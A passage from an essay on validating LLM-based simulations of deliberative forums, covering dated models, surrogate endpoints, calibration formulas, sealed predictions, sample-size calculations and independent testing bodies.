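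A model trained only on text written before a certain date would remove the last of these problems. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens (word fragments) of older text. They trained it to follow instructions in vocabulary taken from historical documents, and compiled 2,344 events to test both its knowledge and its ignorance of what came later. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces similar models for Polish, describes another family, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

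With such a model, a researcher could create British personas from 1913, have them deliberate about votes for women, and see whether they move towards the equal voting rights that Parliament granted in 1928. But the comparison would be with a society that had gone through a world war rather than spent fifteen years reflecting. The model's information about the people of 1913 would also come mainly from what they published, which leaves out most of them.

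Later knowledge can also enter a test by other routes. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) notes that in financial forecasting, a dated model does not protect a test if the software that finds its reading material has learned from later text. A modern researcher could have a similar effect by writing the briefing, or by choosing votes for women as the topic because the cause succeeded. Fine-tuning a modern model on old books would not keep later knowledge out either. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) observes that one such model, MonadGPT, has no real cutoff.

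Dated models may be more useful for checking simulations of short forums. *Wieszcz-XIX* also describes ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. The 2016 version cannot have been trained on the result of the 2017 Shin-Kori poll. But quality is a problem. TiMaGPT, an earlier series built for the same purpose, consists of very small models that can only continue a text, so they would make poor deliberators. A better dated model would prevent contamination, but the human forums available for comparison would still be just as short.

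### Heart drugs and buried waste

Doctors often have to judge a treatment before the outcome they care about occurs, so they use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the later outcome. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats had a higher risk of sudden death. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats very well, and many doctors prescribed them, assuming the drugs would save lives.

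The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that assumption. It enrolled patients who had passed the short-term test, meaning the drugs had suppressed their extra heartbeats, and randomly gave them either the drug or a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991). Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo, so the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

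Agreement with a weekend forum is a surrogate in the same sense, since it stands in for a judgment that nobody can observe. Doctors trust blood pressure as a surrogate because trials of many drugs tracked who had a stroke and showed that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. Nobody can wait for the end of idealized reflection, so the link between agreement with a forum and the real outcome can be supported only by argument.

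Some models in the earth sciences are a closer equivalent, because they also make predictions that no one alive can check, such as how radioactive waste will move underground over thousands of years. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), argue that agreement with measurements can never establish that such a model is true, because natural systems are open to influences the model leaves out, different models can fit the same data, and errors within a model can cancel each other out. A match gives the model partial support, but its predictions may still fail in the future even if it fits past data.

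In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), the philosopher Wendy Parker argues that since scientists already know climate models are not literally true, they should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. A model might be good enough to project the average global temperature but not the rainfall in one valley. By this standard, a simulation's match with weekend forums supports using it to forecast such forums, but using it for a thousand years of reflection is a different purpose and needs its own justification.

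Climate scientists have reasons to trust their models' projections of a future they can't yet observe. Energy will be conserved in 2100 as it is now, and records of ice ages let scientists test the models on conditions very unlike the present. There are no known laws of this kind for simulated deliberators, and no comparable records for testing them.

### What early success and early failure show

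The best argument for extrapolation would use forums of many lengths. Suppose a simulation stays within 3 points of the human result in forums lasting two hours, two days, two weeks and a year, with no sign that its errors grow. Suppose also that it responds as people do when researchers change the briefing, and that pairs of human panels that start 20 points apart finish 5 points apart, which gives an r of 0.25 for a whole forum. The formula then limits the error to 3/(1 − 0.25) = 4 points, however many similar forums follow. That would be a respectable argument for trusting the simulation somewhat beyond a year, as long as people and agents kept responding in the same way.

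The case would be stronger for narrow questions. There may be only a few dozen serious arguments about whether to finish a reactor, and people who have heard them all might have little reason to change their minds over the next century. Some human evidence fits this. Among Shin-Kori panel members who took a side, support hardly changed in the final three-day session. In an online poll about a health screening programme, 11 of 14 opinions were less stable between the first two surveys than between later ones. But the UK assembly members' growing concern suggests that opinion can also keep changing long after the experts have left, and there may always be new arguments about the distant future.

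Early tests are more powerful in the other direction. If the aim is to predict what these particular people would conclude, a good simulation must resemble them over the first weekend as well as over the following centuries. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a simulation would stay close to people over a very long deliberation. If it would, it should match them over a weekend about 95 percent of the time. If it wouldn't, it might still match them 60 percent of the time, since many different processes look alike at first. By Bayes' theorem, a match raises the probability to

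0.95/(0.95 + 0.60) = 61 percent,

while a mismatch lowers it to

0.05/(0.05 + 0.40) = 11 percent.

The inputs are invented, but any similar numbers give the same asymmetry. Someone could excuse an early mismatch by claiming that the agents reason better than people, but they would then need evidence for that claim.

Repeating the test helps less than it seems to. Ten weekend matches would raise the odds from even to about 99 to 1 if they were independent pieces of evidence. But they all test the same short horizon, so a simulation that drifts by a fraction of a point each round could pass all ten.

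The wrong starting opinions in current simulations stop mattering in a long run only if agents and people are moving toward the same final opinions. Under the halfway rule, a starting error of 30 points would then fall below one point after five rounds. In the Shin-Kori replay, the models did move closer together, but on the opposite side from the panel.

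## What a credible validation programme would require

Psychologists and survey researchers already use language models in place of human subjects, so they have had to work out what evidence would justify the substitution. Their proposals are a good starting point for simulated deliberation, although a forum poses difficulties that a single survey question does not.

### Informal checks and statistical calibration

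*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes informal checks, which it calls heuristic, from statistical calibration. In an informal check, a researcher shows that simulated answers resemble human answers in one study, then relies on the simulation alone in a related one. The researcher might show that the effects run in the same direction, or that readers can't tell which answers came from people. Statistical calibration uses human answers from the study itself to measure and remove the model's error.

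Good results on informal checks can mislead. In the largest exercise that Hullman and colleagues describe, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects in 156 published experiments. But they also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where the human effect was not significant. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review in which 22 of 35 papers on social simulation relied mainly on an even weaker test, whether the agents seemed believable.

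Hullman and colleagues set two conditions for using simulated answers without correction. The model must not have been trained on the questions, and its errors must be unrelated to whatever the researcher is studying. The second condition is much harder to meet. They cite a demonstration in which a model labelled 90 percent of cases correctly, yet estimates based on its labels were off by about 30 percent. In a simulated forum, if the agents' errors were larger after discussion than before, a researcher would mistake the change in error for an effect of discussion.

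Calibration avoids the second condition by measuring the error. Suppose a forum of 400 people ends with 58 percent in favour of a policy, while agents built from the same 400 people end with 45 percent. The model is 13 points too low for these people. The researcher also runs 10,000 agents with profiles drawn from the census, and 47 percent of them end in favour. The corrected estimate is 47 + 13 = 60 percent. It is higher than the forum's own result because the model's answers suggest that the panel happened to include slightly too few of the kinds of people who support the policy. If Y is a person's answer and f(X) is the model's prediction from that person's profile X, then

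corrected estimate = average of f(X) over the large simulated sample + average of Y − f(X) over the human sample.

Wei and Zhu (2026) explain in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that combining a model's predictions with human answers works even when the model is badly wrong on average. The gain depends on how well the predictions track differences between people. If the model predicts a share R² of the variation in their answers, n human answers become about as informative as n/(1 − R²) answers would be without the model. An R² of 0.10 would make the Shin-Kori panel of 471 as informative as a panel of about 523.

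The gains so far are small. Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys. Ordinary statistical models trained on survey data increased the effective sample size by 7 to 12 percent, and language models increased it by less. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones raised the effective sample size to 11,275 at most. They also report that *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) achieved gains of up to 14 percent using 100 human answers. They ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to measure the model's error would be just as happy using those answers alone.

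A correction may also fail outside the conditions in which people gave their answers. In the Shin-Kori replay, GPT-6-luna's agents started 12.5 points too high and ended 14.2 points too low. Subtracting the first-wave error from the final result would have nearly doubled the final error, to 26.7 points. Calibration can make a real forum's result slightly more precise, but the forum still has to take place. To use a simulation where there is no forum, a researcher has to know how far its accuracy carries over to new questions and conditions.

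### Naming the use first

Before running a simulation, researchers should state what they will use it for. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, argue that stronger claims need stronger tests. Researchers who only want ideas for further research need to check that a result doesn't depend on one prompt or one model. Advice on policy needs the most testing, because officials may take simulated effects for predictions. In their experiments with a ten-round game in which players cooperate or defect, changing only the format of a persona's text moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points and another model's by 1 point.

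A simulated forum has at least five possible uses: identifying arguments, piloting the design of a real forum, forecasting its result, replacing it, and continuing its deliberation for longer than people have time to take part. Researchers should set a pass mark for their chosen use in advance. Otherwise, a team whose simulation fails to predict the final vote could decide afterwards that the simulation was only meant to identify arguments.

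### Sealed predictions and rival forecasts

Before the forum meets, the researchers should give an outside body their prompts, the exact version of the model and the predicted results, with a range for each. The forum should take place after the model's training data end, so that the data cannot include its results. The model should also have no internet access, since the forum may be in the news. This kind of test is practical. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), language models predicted the winners of 12 groups and 32 knockout matches at the 2026 football World Cup before each round began. But Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with human subjects, only one of which compared the model's predictions on new scenarios with human predictions.

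Validating simulated deliberators against a deliberative poll needs two sealed predictions. Researchers would make the first before anyone surveys the panel, to test whether the agents start with the same opinions as the participants. They would make the second after seeing the first-wave answers but before the discussion, to test whether the agents change their opinions as people do.

A credible validation programme should compare the simulation with four simpler forecasts. One is that opinions will not change, with undecided people split in the same proportions as everyone else. Another is the model's answer when asked once, without personas or discussion, what the panel will conclude.

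The third rival is a simple regression, fitted to earlier polls, that predicts people's final answers from their first answers, age, education and party. Wei and Zhu's results suggest that it could be hard to beat. The last rival is a group of human forecasters, such as people who have organized forums before, who see the same briefing and survey results. Language models may have a better chance of beating this group. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) describes a study led by Luke Hewitt in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments at least as well as human forecasters did on average. However, those experiments did not involve days of discussion.

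The predictions should cover the spread of opinion and how much each person's views change, as well as the averages. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviews 21 studies and finds that most checked averages, while fewer checked variance. The studies that checked variance usually found the models' answers less diverse than people's.

### Assigning people to different forums

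To find out whether simulated participants change their views for the right reasons, organizers need to vary what real participants do. They would first recruit people willing to attend, then randomly assign them to read a briefing, read it and discuss it for one day, or read it and discuss it for three days. A control group would only take the survey twice. The simulation must reproduce the differences between these groups.

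In this invented example, the figures are percentages in favour of a policy at the end.

| | Survey only | Briefing only | One day of discussion | Three days of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 52 | 60 | 63 |
| Simulator P | 42 | 44 | 52 | 55 |
| Simulator Q | 50 | 61 | 62 | 63 |

Simulator P's estimates are all 8 points too low, but the differences between them are correct. Simulator Q predicts the three-day result exactly, but in its simulation nearly all the change comes from the briefing. A ministry that only wants to forecast this three-day forum should prefer Q, but an organizer deciding whether discussion is worth paying for should prefer P, because Q's results would suggest that posting everyone a booklet works almost as well. P's constant error is also easy to correct with a small human sample.

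If the budget allowed, a further group could provide the missing human version of the sealed monologue.

### How many people, and how many forums

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives no universal minimum for the number of human respondents, because the number needed depends on factors such as how much the answers vary and whether the researcher is interested in subgroups. In a forum, it also depends on how alike people in the same room become.

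With ten people to a room and an assumed correlation of 0.05 between their final opinions, as in the earlier example, the variance of the result is 1.45 times what it would be if everyone were independent. A panel of 471 is then worth about 325 independent people. When opinion is close to evenly split, the standard error is √(0.25/325), or 2.8 points. An 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between the forum and the simulation, at the usual 5 percent significance level, requires a gap of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. That is about 8 points. For other gaps, the number of people needed is

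n = 1.45 × 2.80² × 0.25 / gap².

| Gap to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 280 |
| 8 points | 440 |
| 5 points | 1,100 |
| 3 points | 3,200 |

The formula assumes that the researchers run the simulation often enough for its own random variation not to matter.

Failing to detect a gap between the simulation and the real forum does not show that the simulation is accurate. With 471 people, a test would miss a 6-point error about four times in ten. A simulation should therefore pass only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the permitted error. With a 90 percent interval and a permitted error of 3 points, the test would need about 3,450 people to give a perfectly accurate simulation an 80 percent chance of passing.

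Comparing differences between groups takes even more people. Detecting a 10-point error in the simulated difference between the briefing-only and discussion groups takes about 480 people in each group, and detecting a 3-point error takes about 5,300. The organizers can reduce these numbers by adjusting for people's first answers. If first and final answers have a correlation of 0.7, about half as many people are enough.

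A single very large forum would still be a poor use of 3,200 people, because they would all read the same booklet and hear the same experts. Suppose these shared influences typically move a forum's result by 3 points either way. The standard error for one forum of 3,200 is then √(3² + 1.1²) = 3.2 points, and the smallest reliably detectable gap is about 9 points. Seven forums of about 457 people, each with its own briefing writers, experts and moderators, would reduce the standard error to √(3²/7 + 1.1²) = 1.6 points and the smallest detectable gap to about 4. The differences between the seven results would also provide the first direct estimate of the noise ceiling for a question.

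### Longer forums and different simulators

The length of the forums should increase in steps, perhaps from half a day to a weekend, then two weeks, then six months. At each step, the researchers would publish how the simulation's error has grown and predict how large it will be at the next length.

Suppose the error is 1 point after half a day and 2 points after two days. The error doubled when the forum's length quadrupled, so it may grow with the square root of the length. It would then be about 5 points after two weeks, which seven panels could probably detect, and about 27 points after a year. If the error in the two-week forums is still 2 points, that would be some evidence that errors die away, as the bound on accumulated error requires.

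The researchers must also decide in advance how many simulated rounds correspond to a day of human discussion. Otherwise, they can stop the simulation at whichever round happens to match the human results. They could estimate the number from the half-day forums and keep it for all the others.

Models from several developers should make each prediction. When their predictions differ widely, as those of the six models did at the start of the Shin-Kori replay, the conclusion depends on the choice of simulator and nobody should rely on it. Even models that agree may share a bias, so the spread between their predictions is only the minimum uncertainty a user should assume.

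The set-up can matter as much as the model. Cummins tried 252 combinations of model, settings, personal details and ways of presenting the questions to simulate 85 people's answers about two social attitudes. The correlation between the two attitudes was 0.26 among the real people, but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 among the simulated ones, depending on the combination. Raising the randomness setting from 1 to 1.5 changed the most accurate combination's estimate from 0.24 to −0.18. Each team should therefore name one main set-up in advance and report how much the result changes under reasonable alternatives.

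### Judging the reasoning

The people the agents represent can help judge whether the agents reason as they do. After the final survey, each participant could read three short sets of reasons for their own position and choose the one closest to their own thinking. One set would come from their agent, one from the agent of someone else of the same age, sex and party, and one from the model without a persona. If people choose their own agent's reasons only about a third of the time, the personas capture nothing individual about their reasons. Even if people usually chose their own agent's reasons, that would not show that those reasons led the agent to its position.

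Another test concerns the reasoning of the group. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, applies the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists have used in 19 real deliberations, to groups of agents. Participants rate a few dozen statements about an issue and rank some policies. For each pair of participants, the researcher calculates how similar their ratings are, ρ(C), and how similar their rankings are, ρ(P), both as correlations. Then

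DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |ρ(C) − ρ(P)|.

If every pair had a correlation of 0.8 on the statements and 0.7 on the policies, the index would be 0.8. A group can score highly while its members disagree about policy, if those who disagree also see the issue differently. The index could be especially useful for citizens' assemblies, because their written recommendations are hard to compare.

Flechtner reports on 1,980 runs with five agents each, on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, but the agents' views were only about a third as diverse. Their views also moved further apart during discussion, whereas people's usually move closer together. The untrained digital twins in DEBATE instead converged too much, so testers can't assume they know in advance which way a simulation will err.

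### Who runs the tests

An independent body should choose the questions, hold the sealed predictions and publish every result, including the failures. Suppose 20 teams enter simulators with no real skill, and each has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If only the teams that pass publish their results, their simulators will look validated.

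The body could also choose the questions at random. Hullman and colleagues describe a method in which researchers list all the cases they care about and then test a random sample of them. The average error in the sample is a fair estimate of the average error for the whole list, even if the model has memorized some of the cases. A national programme might list 40 policy questions and hold forums on eight of them. The list would also show which questions a passing result applied to.

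### What a pass would allow

| Use | What the simulation must do | What a pass would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Surfacing arguments | produce most of the arguments that real participants raise, including those of small groups | a checklist for people who write briefings |
| Piloting a forum | reproduce the differences between randomly assigned groups | a choice of which designs to try with people |
| Forecasting a result | beat all four rival forecasts on new questions | published forecasts for similar forums, with an error range |
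| Standing in for a forum | also predict subgroups and reasons, with regular checks against real forums | advice on minor questions that would never get a forum |
| Extending a forum | keep its errors small as forums get longer | cautious forecasts for somewhat longer forums |

Using a simulation to surface arguments requires the least validation, since the main risk is that it misses some. In the Shin-Kori poll, 59 members wrote in that people living near the plants needed protection or compensation, and a simulation that never raised this would be a poor guide for whoever wrote the briefing. Jang and colleagues consider surfacing arguments a more promising use than imitating a public, but say it needs its own benchmarks of human arguments, which they did not have.

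Piloting requires a simulator that, like simulator P, accurately predicts the differences between forum designs. Novelli and colleagues would like to know, for example, whether expert presentations make people more deferential than reading on their own does. Even a simulator that passed validation should only be used to narrow the choice of designs before a trial with people. In one set of simulated experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, models correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and both misses were among the smaller effects. Many differences between forum designs are probably small too.

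A passing result in forecasting would apply only to the model tested and to the kinds of question, country and forum that the programme had covered. A new version of the model would have to pass the tests itself.

Replacing a forum with a simulation also leaves citizens without a say, however accurate the simulation is. Flechtner accepts language models as tools that help people reason but thinks current evidence does not support treating them as deliberators in their own right. A government might reasonably use a well-tested simulation on a minor question when the alternative is to consult nobody. Whether it may do so on an important question is a political decision that test results cannot settle.

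Tests with people can only partly validate a simulation used to extend a forum. They can support a forecast for a forum somewhat longer than any yet held, but not for a thousand years of reflection. For forecasts that long, a simulation that had passed every other test would deserve more attention than one that had failed, but those results alone wouldn't justify trusting it.

### Cost, tuning and questions without precedent

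The full programme would be expensive, since seven citizens' assemblies on a single question would cost nearly 13 million euros at the average of 1.8 million each. But many simulators would fail the cheap tests first. In the Shin-Kori replay, five of the six models started further from the panel than chance could explain, which a survey is enough to detect. Researchers could also add sealed predictions to forums that governments are already planning, at very little extra cost. A government that wants one answer would still do better to hold the forum. The larger tests make financial sense only if many later decisions would rely on the simulator.

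Developers could also tune their simulators to the test. Cummins shows how easily trying many set-ups can produce an impressive result. The human data were repeatedly split at random into two halves. In 99.7 percent of splits, at least one simulated set-up came closer to one half's correlation than the other half did, though on average fewer than half of the set-ups did so.

The programme should let developers tune on past forums as much as they like, but allow each team only one entry for forums that have not happened yet. Tuning is a real improvement if it makes predictions on new questions better, as fine-tuning did for the digital twins in DEBATE. But a simulator tuned only on weekend forums might not predict longer ones well, so the programme should also withhold some of its longest forums from developers.

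Some of the most important questions have no human precedent, such as how to govern a technology that nobody has built. People can still deliberate about unfamiliar things if someone explains them, so organizers could brief a panel on an invented institution and test whether the simulation matches the panel less closely than it does on familiar subjects. If its error rose from 3 points on familiar questions to 12 on invented ones, its answers to still stranger questions would deserve little trust. If the error stayed at 3, that would be somewhat encouraging.

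This approach fails when a question depends on ideas that no participant could learn in the time available. Researchers would then have no human answers to average for the calibration formula and could compare the simulators only with one another.
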